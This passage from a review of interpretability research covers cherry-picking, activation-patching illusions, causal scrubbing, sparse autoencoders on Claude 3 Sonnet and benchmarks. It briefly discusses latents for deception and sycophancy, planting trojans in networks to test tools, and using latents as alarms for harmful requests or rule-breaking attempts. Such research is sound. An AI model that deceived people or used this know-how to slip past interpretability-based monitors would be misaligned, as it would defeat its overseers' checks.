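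The disagreement also depends on forecasts about AGI. DeepMind's researchers want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results that would help if AGI arrived in two to five years. They expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, in which case a fix that works today without anyone knowing why would be much less useful. The DeepMind team maintains that short feedback loops would be right even if AGI were twenty years away, so agreeing on dates would reduce the disagreement but not end it.

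Gao and DeepMind also disagree about what should count as progress in the meantime. Gao would accept a circuit that passes a stricter test of faithfulness, while DeepMind would ask what the circuit lets anyone do. Lindsey agrees with DeepMind on this, but with Gao on how free the research should be before then. He differs from DeepMind mostly on how long undirected exploration should last. He would allow a month or two, while DeepMind would allow two weeks, though it concedes that he may be right about his own team.

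None of them wants the others to stop, but they disagree about which kind of work the next researcher should take up. The answer depends partly on how many people already do each kind. The DeepMind team's impression is that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven science, but it finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

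## Cherry-picked examples and how evidence is now selected

A reader who sees only the examples somebody chose to show can't tell how common they are, or how many would have turned up by luck. This is true even if every neuron that a paper displays behaves just as the paper describes, so Casper can charge researchers with cherry-picking without accusing anyone of inventing results.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher inspects 1,000 neurons that respond to nothing in particular, reading the ten sentences that activate each one most. If ten unrelated sentences seem to share a theme 2% of the time, she should expect about 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 neurons to look meaningful by chance, so she is almost certain to find at least five. If she publishes the best five, a reader may calculate the probability of five such coincidences in a row as 0.02⁵,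 or about three in a billion, and conclude that the neurons really detect something. That reasoning would be right only if she had named the five neurons before inspecting them.

The researcher could correct for inspecting many neurons by requiring stronger evidence for each theme. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of neurons inspected. With 1,000 neurons, a theme would count only if chance would produce it less than once in 20,000 tries. Or she could draw fifty neurons at random and report on all of them. About one would look meaningful, which would show readers how rare such neurons are.

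### What the early articles disclosed

Casper's main examples were *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generated images, and *Zoom In*. *Feature Visualization* was more open about selection than his charge suggests. It describes one set of images in a caption as "hand-picked for interpretability", and an appendix shows the images for every channel of the network, good and bad. The article also shows how a single image can mislead. One neuron's image looked like the top of a dog's head, though one of the real photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon. When the researchers generated several different images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and they concluded that it responded mostly to the texture of fur.

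*Feature Visualization* also reports that random directions in a network's activations often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. Researchers don't expect training to give a randomly chosen direction a meaning, so if such directions often look meaningful, looking meaningful is weak evidence that a neuron or direction has a meaning.

Olah and colleagues warned readers of *Zoom In* that they might be painting "an overly rosy picture", and pointed to a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. They also acknowledged that many researchers were deeply sceptical about meaningful features. They offered seven arguments for the curve detectors, most of which go well beyond showing pictures. They drew synthetic curves at many angles and checked that each detector fired only near its own angle. They rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and the next started.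 They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got something that behaved much like the original. They conceded that none of this ruled out the detectors also responding to a rare second stimulus, and that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the circuit.

This is strong evidence about curve detectors. But the essay also claims that the typical neuron, or at least the typical direction, is understandable, and it bases this on "thousands of hours" of experience rather than a random sample. Casper's charge is fair against that general claim, but much less so against the claim about curves. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, presents its study as a response to disagreement among researchers about whether networks are made of meaningful features. One thorough case is a good answer to someone who thinks there are no such features. The article also expresses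 the hope that networks can be completely reverse-engineered if every neuron is meaningful, but no number of well-chosen cases can establish that every neuron is.

### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that honest inspection of examples can mislead even when chance is not to blame. They fed a large set of questions from Quora to BERT, a language model from Google, and read the ones that activated neuron 221 in the last layer most strongly. These questions asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". With sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that open with a date. With sentences from novels, the top examples described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of something. Anyone who had used only one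 of the datasets would have confidently published a label based on just one of these patterns.

The researchers then measured how often this happens by showing two annotators sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were the top examples for some direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%). The measured 14% is seven times the invented 2% above. At that rate, 140 of a thousand meaningless neurons would look meaningful. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

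But 80% is far more than 14%, so coincidence can't be the main explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mostly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end of a dataset in any direction tend to be similar. Checking a second dataset would often remove the illusion, but a statistical correction for the number of neurons inspected would not. Casper cited the paper in his sixth post and suggested that the cat-and-car neuron might be the same kind of illusion.

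### The dispute over patched directions

Researchers had hoped that interventions would protect them from this kind of mistake. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably carries the landmark's location. By 2023 some researchers were patching a single direction within a component, which they found by automatically searching for the direction that changed the output most.

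Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed without identifying anything the model normally uses. Their simplest example is a tiny network that copies its input. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the middle value plus the last one. The first value is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The middle value is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were not always zero. The last value carries *x* to the output.

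We can now patch a run on the input 1 with values from a run on the input 5, along a direction that mixes the disconnected and dormant values equally. Because the disconnected value differs between the two runs, the patch has something to transfer, and it raises both values by 2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the input 5 would produce. A researcher would report that this direction carries the signal, even though it contributes nothing to the output in ordinary use.

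The researchers then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing "Mary and John went to the shops" with the right name. They searched for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, both in the MLP of layer 8, which the original circuit study had given no significant role, and in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patched again.

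| What was patched | Reduction in preference | After removing the disconnected part | Share of answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | not applicable | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

The direction in the residual stream passes the check, but the one in the MLP layer mostly fails it. The large effect of patching that single MLP direction is also odd, since patching the whole layer slightly helps the model.

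Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the criticized search method, responded in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They rejected the word "illusion" and mainly argued that good explanations also fail the check. They applied it to the last value in the tiny network, which both sides agree carries the signal. After they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the patch from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect.

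This is clever but doesn't quite work. The fifth comes from leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length one, and once the remaining part is rescaled to that length, the patch gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make matters worse for their opponents, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. Rescaling still doesn't rescue the toy example, because the rescaled check also passes the direction that mixes the disconnected and dormant values. With only one output, there is only one direction left to test. The original paper had warned that its labels for the tiny network were artificial.

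The objections to the experiments are better. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of the answers, while their own studies routinely reach much higher figures (around 85% in one of them). They took the 4.2% to mean that the search had found nothing. The other measure, which tracks the model's preference between answers, can mislead, since a drop in confidence from 50.5% to 50.25% halves that preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the low rate of changed answers, arguing that several components usually share a task and that three such patches together would change the prediction. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues said that a method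 that learns its parameters needs many training examples and separate ones for the test.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The reply reproduced the main figures (about 70% and 4% of answers changed), accepted that the phenomenon will be common in MLP layers, and called the original paper "extremely valuable". The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call a direction that works through a normally dormant route a fact about the network's geometry or a mistake about its computation. For someone who wants to know how the model behaves in ordinary use, it is a mistake. An automatic search picks the best from an unlimited number of directions. This is the same kind of selection as a researcher picking five neurons from a thousand, but faster, so it needs the same precautions.

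### How much of a model the explanations recover

Ryan Greenblatt made a stronger charge in a comment under Charbel-Raphaël's essay. He wrote that what people explain is "extremely cherry picked", and that even so, replacing part of a model with its explanation typically makes the model perform worse than a much smaller one. If he is right, selection has hidden less than one might think, because even the chosen explanations do poorly when measured. Explanations of the average component would presumably do worse still.

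Greenblatt had helped to design a way to measure this, called causal scrubbing, which he and seven colleagues published in 2022 in work associated with the non-profit Redwood Research. In this test, which Gao recommends, a researcher swaps activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that only detects whether a number is even, where activations from any other even number should work just as well. For the chat model in the earlier examples, someone who thinks a component registers only whether a request is harmful could replace its activations on the bomb question with those from a question about poison. The model should still refuse. If it becomes less likely to refuse, the component was doing something else as well.

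The score compares the network's loss (its average error) before and after the swaps. Suppose the loss is normally 4, rises to 10 when the activations come from completely random inputs, and is 7 after scrubbing. The hypothesis then recovers (10 − 7) / (10 − 4), or 50%, of the performance.

Greenblatt thought the work on curve detectors had recovered about half of the performance. These were the best-studied case in the field, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) had traced them down to the weights. But he estimated that recovering half corresponded to well under 10% of the computation used to train those neurons, because early improvements take little computation and later ones take much more. To continue the invented example, suppose each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 1, so that the network needed a million units to get from 10 to 4. A network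 with a loss of 7 needs only a thousand units, or 0.1% of the total. To match a network trained with 90% of the computation, an explanation would have to recover more than 99% of the performance, which is about where Greenblatt set his bar for ambitious success.

Greenblatt offered his figures for the curve detectors as rough guesses in a comment. His general point has held up better, since even Gao reports scores of zero on the strictest metrics. But Greenblatt's standard is right only if the goal is complete understanding. An engineer who wants to detect harmful requests may need only a single direction, and doesn't care how much of the network's loss it explains.

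Causal scrubbing did not become a routine requirement, partly for practical reasons. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially and each path needs its own computation. That paper's method automates the search for circuits by testing only whether each path matters, not what information it carries. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests.

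### From chosen examples to sampled ones

The clearest change in practice came from Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a very small language model and wanted to show that its latents were easier to understand than the model's neurons. They presented some latents in detail, as earlier work had, but they also drew latents and neurons at random, and one author rated them without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, not only the strongest, and rated 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons. Scores went up to 14 and were higher for explanations that were confident, specific and consistent with the examples. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

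The only rater was also an author, which isn't ideal, but the blinding matters more than his affiliation, and such a large gap is hard to attribute to personal taste. This design answers Casper's charge for the claim it tests.

In August 2024, Anthropic replaced the human rater with a language model, and its *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe two tests. The contrastive test begins with a list of about a hundred concepts, from photosynthesis to gaslighting. For each concept, a model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves the concept. The researchers look for latents that fire on one sentence and not the other, show Claude the inputs that activate such a latent most strongly, and ask which of the two sentences set it off. The team had often seen a latent fire on one prompt but not on another that fitted its label equally well. A "flower" latent might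 fire for one kind of flower but not another. The test penalises such loose labels. In the sort test, Claude is given the top examples for two latents and must pick which latent a further example belongs to. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

The team used these tests to compare six autoencoder designs, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. The newer designs beat the standard one, but the tests could not distinguish the newer designs from each other. Anthropic admitted that the tests measure only one notion of interpretability, a concept it called nebulous. The choice of tests was also somewhat circular, because the team began with many possible metrics and kept three that tended to improve as training loss improved, assuming that lower loss means better latents. Google DeepMind later concluded that it did not know what such improvements meant.

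Sampling and blind rating can't rule out features that look interpretable but reflect nothing the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. The paper shows a similar effect in a BERT with random weights, where some activations correlate with whether a film review is positive and a probe trained on them beats chance. It also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable latents in untrained language models. A blind rater would rate such latents highly because they are easy to describe, even though an untrained model has learned nothing. The remedy is to run the whole analysis on a randomised copy of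 the network and report only results that exceed the copy's.

Anthropic's reform for circuits was more modest. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues disclosed in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the paper's examples were successes. They wrote that they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work even in these examples. *Zoom In* reported no comparable success rate. But the researchers chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, so the one-quarter figure doesn't predict how often the method would work on other people's prompts.

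By then the principle was no longer controversial. Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, Lindsey and Nanda, list three steps of reverse engineering: taking the network apart, describing the parts, and testing whether the descriptions are true.

Practice seems to lag behind. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (October 2026) reports that researchers still frequently delete one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), see performance fall, and conclude that the head was responsible. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the one whose deletion causes the largest drop will look important even if the differences are mostly noise. The paper recommends choosing the head on one set of data and testing it on another, in comparison with random heads and heads from the same layer. It also recommends a measure on which the model's score can still fall, because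 a model already at the minimum score will seem unaffected by any deletion.

A single methods paper can't show what the whole field does, but there would have been little reason to write it if these controls were standard. Together with Anthropic's own figures, it suggests that researchers rely less on case studies to support claims about features than they did in 2020, but still rely mostly on them for claims about circuits. In 2022, Räuker and colleagues asked for tasks drawn at random or chosen by an adversary. For circuits, that would mean letting someone else choose the prompts and deciding in advance what counts as an explanation.

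## Toy settings and the move to large models

Choosing examples at random keeps researchers from picking the ones they prefer, but a finding about a small network may still not hold for a large one. Casper doubted that circuit research would carry over to large models because it had studied tasks whose solutions a person could guess in advance, and each explanation had still taken experts a lot of work.

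Casper explained the connection in the fifth post of his series, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. He thought that testing an account of what a network is doing might not be very difficult, and he considered causal scrubbing an exciting tool for this. Finding the account is harder because it amounts to writing a program that does what the network does, and computer scientists have written textbooks on how difficult it is to generate programs automatically. Even translation between Python and Java was only partly automatic and relied on many hand-written rules, though people designed both languages to be readable, unlike the numbers that make up a trained network.

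The published circuit studies mostly avoided this difficulty because they examined tasks that are easy to program, such as modular addition. Casper thought that solving toy problems by hand brings real interpretability no closer, just as writing toy programs by hand does not advance automatic programming. Other researchers had already built automated methods that turn networks into decision trees or short programs, and he thought some of this work was ahead of circuit research in pursuing the same goal. He admitted that these methods had not scaled well either.

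Part of this argument is outdated, because Casper's evidence that language models were poor at translating code came from 2020, and they have since become far better at programming. But a model that translates Java well was trained on a great deal of Java, and there is no comparable collection of large networks paired with correct explanations to train on.

### What a toy problem can teach

A commenter on the post thought Casper had overstated his case. The commenter wrote that there are "a huge number of cases" in science in which toy problems led to theories that helped with real ones, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can prove useful in ways that are hard to predict.

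Casper accepted the history but thought toy problems in this field were fundamentally easier than real ones. A physicist who studies a ball rolling down a smooth slope ignores friction but keeps gravity, which she wants to understand. If Casper is right, a circuit researcher who studies modular addition leaves out the very thing he wants to understand. Casper also expected toy work to lead to competitive engineering eventually, and saw no clear trend towards it after six years of circuit research. He called the appeal to unpredictable benefits "a little hand-wavy", because it was far from obvious that the benefits would favour safety in particular.

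A more modest defence of toy problems is that they let researchers try immature methods with few resources. A new method often performs too badly at first to justify a large experiment, and researchers can discard the methods that later fail to scale. This defence seems right, but it requires somebody to run the large experiment eventually. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best example of a method that got one. Anthropic's researchers first showed that SAE latents were readable in a single-layer transformer, and eight months later they tried the method on a commercial model.

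### Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024. They trained three SAEs on the activations of one layer near the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token.

Many of these latents were quite abstract. The same latent could respond to a topic in several languages and in images, even though the researchers had not specified which concepts the method should find. They also found latents related to security flaws in code, bias, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous content such as bioweapons. They cautioned against reading too much into this, since a model can represent lying without lying. They also steered the model by turning latents up or down. The best-known result was "Golden Gate Claude",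 a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up.

AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praised the team for showing that the approach works on a production-scale model, but worried about naming latents after the examples that activate them strongly. The paper gives some grounds for this worry. The researchers rated how well each latent's label fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the fit got worse as activations weakened. The bridge latent, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, concluded from the plots that one could trust latents only above an activation level of about 0.3 or 0.4, which few activations reach. He also doubted that one latent stood for Rwanda, since it did not fire on the word "Rwanda".

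The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude had. Strong activation was also a poor guide to importance. In one example, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose deletion affected the output most. Ranking latents by attribution, which estimates each one's influence on the output, identified eight of those ten.

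Only a test on a large model can show whether a method works at that size. Chris Leong made this point in the comments under Casper's review of the paper. People might have expected larger models to need better-optimised techniques, or to be easier to read because they have room for more separate directions. Independent researchers could run many other experiments on SAEs but not this one, because they had neither the model nor the computing power. Joseph Bloom, who works on SAEs, told Burget that scale was basically the point of the paper. He thought it unproductive to criticise the team for not proving interpretability useful if that had not been its aim.

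Aaron Scher, another commenter, complained that the paper used no benchmarks and, apart from a brief passage in an appendix, did not test SAEs against other methods. For example, the team could have turned down the sycophancy latents and checked whether the model's score on a sycophancy test improved. Scher also looked at a latent that supposedly represented the danger of uncontrollable AI, an example he admitted he had cherry-picked, and found that some of the texts that activated it most weakly were plainly about AI risk.

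Suppose an engineer uses a latent as an alarm for harmful requests in the chat model from the earlier examples. If some obvious requests for bombs barely activate the latent, she has to set the threshold close to zero to catch them. The alarm will then also go off for everything else that activates the latent weakly, and much of that will be irrelevant, according to the paper's ratings.

### Casper's ten predictions

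Casper published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May, sixteen days before it appeared. A question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces them with their probabilities. The last column gives Casper's verdict from the day the paper came out.

| The paper will include | Probability | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People judging by eye whether the inputs that activate a latent make sense | 99% | Yes |
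| 2. Steering with latents chosen because they look interpretable | 95% | Yes |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods which adjust few weights | 20% | No |
| 5. Evidence that inserting the SAE makes the model worse at things outside the SAE's training data, including harmful ones | 20% | No |
| 6. Finding and removing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
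| 7. Finding and removing a fault that those data did not contain | 5% | No |
| 8. Detecting anomalies, such as attempts to break a model's rules, by how badly the SAE reconstructs them | 15% | No |
| 9. Training the model to withstand deliberate disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| 10. Arbitrary edits to behaviour that nobody chose for convenience | 5% | No |

He reviewed the result in a further post, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*. He called the paper full of "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but said that it underperformed his expectations. To measure this, he gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did, where *p* was the probability he had assigned, and took away *p* points for each thing it did not do. The total is the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of the probabilities:

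$$3 - (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

This result is less disappointing than it sounds. If we treat the predictions as independent, it was the most likely outcome under Casper's own probabilities, at about 25%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score zero on average, but luck alone would typically move the score about one point up or down. The score also counts an experiment that nobody attempted as a failure. Casper had also said in advance that the fourth and fifth items wouldn't really be interpretability.

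So the predictions show that Casper knew what kind of paper Anthropic would write, but not that the paper was surprisingly poor. His better argument, also made beforehand, was that researchers had already done the first three things on his list, and that none of them would show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques. Anthropic had now done them on a much larger model, which answers the charge about toy models but not the charge about usefulness.

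A Manifold question on whether anyone would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, resolved to "no" in June 2025. The person who ran it had presumed the answer was no and left a short time for objections. Even if the presumption was right, researchers could have accomplished anywhere from none to seven of the ten.

### The argument over steering and safety washing

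Zack Davis asked in the comments why steering did not count as a practical task. As he understood it, steering with features found without labels might avoid some of the failures of training on human ratings. Casper liked the steering experiments and had counted them toward the third prediction, but he objected that the researchers had looked for latents and then shown what those latents could do. He wanted them to start from a fixed list of edits, such as one from an earlier paper on model editing, and see how many they could make. He also objected that they had not compared their edits with fine-tuning or other ways of steering. He conceded that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE requires a lot of computation before the first edit, but he did not think this excused having no baseline.

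More seriously, he was starting to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability agenda was better explained by "safety washing", meaning work that makes a company look concerned about safety but does little to improve it. He objected to general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", to the lack of peer review, and to the publicity around each new paper. The paper also did not cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose warning about misleading examples seemed to apply to its methods. He thought this way of presenting the work had consequences, and linked it to a policy memo whose writers treated the problem of understanding AI models as solved.

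The memo came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had written that recent advances "resolved" the black-box problem. Cody Rushing agreed with most of the review but thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for this. He pointed out that Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, and that the paper says it is unclear whether its measures capture "the fundamental thing we care about". Neel Nanda agreed, and concluded that a16z was lying to governments, not that Anthropic's hype had misled it. According to *Lies and deception*, an article on the firm's campaign against a Californian AI bill, a16z partner Martin Casado later retracted the claim.

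Casper called these replies "helpful and basically fair". He agreed that Olah and his colleagues had explained well what remained to be done, but still thought that sweeping claims about interpretable features contributed to the misconception. Two months after the paper, Olah published a note called "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, so the team was not telling other researchers that it had finished.

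Nanda's comment was only about the memo. Nobody in the thread claimed that the paper had shown SAEs to be competitive, and several people shared Casper's concern about its reception. Ryan Greenblatt thought others had systematically overrated this line of work, and that Anthropic's team could do something about it. He thought overrating was especially bad in a field that hopes to detect subtle and dangerous failures. He doubted that listing a model's features could reveal deception without much better technology and much more precise results, and he wanted to see small, useful tools. Leong, who had defended the paper, said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic did not make significant progress within a year in testing its approach's robustness.

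The charge of safety washing is weaker than the rest of the review. A team that sincerely believes in its long-term programme would publish the same experiments, and perhaps promote them just as enthusiastically, so a paper's contents are little evidence of motive. They are better evidence of whether SAEs beat the alternatives, but the review was correct that this paper included almost no tests of that. Casper did praise a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues, who used SAEs to remove an unintended signal from a classifier, as a useful proof of concept on a task that nobody had cherry-picked.

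### Small models that people can check

By late 2025 researchers were divided over the criticism of toy settings. Google DeepMind had largely accepted it and now wanted a further reason for studying toy models or GPT-2 small. Potts likewise urged researchers to analyse problems that matter, instead of choosing toy problems to show off a method and hoping that someone else would use it for something important.

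OpenAI's researchers instead trained new small models to get circuits that a person could check completely. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. A hypothetical ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and every output depends on every input. If training allows only 5,000 nonzero weights, each output depends on about five inputs, and a person can write them down. Researchers using an SAE, by contrast, leave the network's weights unchanged and try to interpret its activations after training.

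To find a circuit, the researchers took a simple task and pruned away as much of the model as they could while it still performed the task well. For a fair comparison, they did the same to ordinary "dense" models that predicted text about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in the dense models. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by keeping more connections.

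Gao and colleagues partly answer Casper's warning that the full network may not use the subnetwork that pruning finds. When they deleted only the few nodes in each circuit, performance dropped severely, so the full model does rely on those nodes. A researcher could still misdescribe what the nodes do, but the mistake is much easier to catch in a circuit this small.

The work makes explanations much better but does little about the guessable tasks. The researchers describe the behaviours they studied as simple, and a sparse model would presumably have to become far more capable before its circuits contained anything a person could not have guessed. The method also requires models trained to be sparse, whereas companies deploy dense ones. The researchers therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" between them. A bridge is a linear map that converts one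 model's activations at a given layer into the other's. They trained the combination to predict text well even when the computation started in one model and continued in the other. If bridges work well enough, a researcher could find a mechanism in the sparse model and look for its counterpart in the dense one. As with Anthropic's circuit graphs, she would then need to know how faithful the readable copy is.

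*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea by testing whether each individual weight has an explanation. A weight can do different things in different circuits, so explaining it in one circuit isn't enough. The researchers tested a sparse model that writes code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and, as a control, Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed their checks, which was not true of the dense models. They also report that a large fraction of all the weights have explanations, but this is less impressive because it includes the zeros, which need no explaining. The researchers hope to apply the same procedure to dense models once someone finds a way to rewrite their weights in a readable form. Nobody knows yet whether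 that will happen, so the approach still rests on the unproven assumption that methods developed on toy models will scale.

### How much of the labour is now automatic

Larger models made the charge about labour more pressing. A person who spent one minute on each of the 34 million latents from a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 283 years.

Researchers have largely accepted this charge. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, including both Casper and Nanda, discussed automating interpretability research as one of the field's open problems. Researchers had already made some progress, including automated searches for circuits and the tests in which Claude judges latents. However, Anthropic asked readers to treat its results from those tests like something a colleague might mention at a lab meeting.

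Other tools try to produce the explanation directly. With an Activation Oracle, a researcher asks a question in ordinary language about a network's activations, and a trained model answers. This takes very little human labour, and the question can concern a behaviour whose mechanism nobody would have guessed. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* extends its concern about invented thoughts to this tool. The tool also does not produce what Casper wanted to automate, a step-by-step account of a mechanism.

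Casper expected proposing explanations to be the bottleneck and thought testing them might be fairly easy. Language models may make testing the bottleneck instead, since they can write a plausible explanation of almost anything in seconds, whether or not it is right. A model could label all 34 million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet without human help, but an engineer would still need to check a label against the network before relying on it.

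## Missing benchmarks and the dispute over what to measure

Räuker and colleagues wanted an equivalent of ImageNet for interpretability. Researchers can count an image classifier's mistakes on ImageNet because people had already labelled the images. Nobody has labelled the features inside a language model, or even knows how many there are, so if a tool reports that a direction in the model represents harmful requests, the researcher has no labels to check that against.

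Researchers can test interpretability tools on networks whose workings they already partly know. They can plant a trojan in a network and see which tools help people find it, or use a compiler such as Tracr to turn a known program into a network that runs it. Both methods give up some realism. A network forced to run a particular program may look unlike anything that ordinary training produces, but if researchers train it in the ordinary way, they can't be sure it learned the program they had in mind.

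Casper's challenge to circuit researchers, the seventh post of his series, ran into this last difficulty. In February 2023 he trained two small networks on labelling rules he had made up and asked researchers to recover the rules, so that they would have to explain tasks they had not chosen. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first, an image classifier that compares handwritten digits with one particular image. They also explained how the second network, a transformer, sorts pairs of numbers, but argued in a follow-up post that nobody could recover its rule because the network had not learned it. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper declared the second challenge solved "with an asterisk". He thought the network was filling in labels from nearby examples instead of following a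 program, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find readable programs in larger networks. The solutions were better and came sooner than he had expected, but he stressed that both networks were toys. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* continue the format with a new model most months, and those networks are also toys.

### Reconstruction against sparsity

Without an answer key, developers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly compared them on something they could compute without one. They ran text through the SAE and recorded how many latents were active on each token, and how well the reconstruction could stand in for the original activations. One common score for the reconstruction is the loss recovered:

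$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each *H* is the model's average error in predicting the next token. *H*<sub>orig</sub> is its error when it runs normally, *H*\* is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and *H*₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the SAE recovers (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 95%. More active latents usually mean a better reconstruction, so researchers plot one against the other. They call a new design better if it reconstructs more accurately with the same number of active latents.

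Most researchers working on new designs in 2024 competed on this measure, including those at Google DeepMind, who later concluded that they had learned little from the competition. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, call the measure necessary but not sufficient. In theory, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would score perfectly with one active latent at a time but explain nothing.

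A more realistic fault is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE of the chat model has one latent for harmful requests and another for requests to build bombs. Since every bomb request is harmful, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by switching off the first whenever the second fires. This improves its sparsity score, but the first latent now fires only on harmful requests that aren't about bombs. An engineer who uses it as an alarm will miss the bomb requests.

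### The benchmarks of 2025

Karvonen and colleagues, who include Nanda, measure an SAE in eight ways instead of one.

| Measure | What earns a good score |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can tell from a latent's description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | One latent, or a few, are enough to detect a known concept |
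| Feature absorption | The latent for a first letter fires on every word that starts with it |
| RAVEL | Swapping latents makes the model place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting one concept's latents spoils the detection of that concept only |

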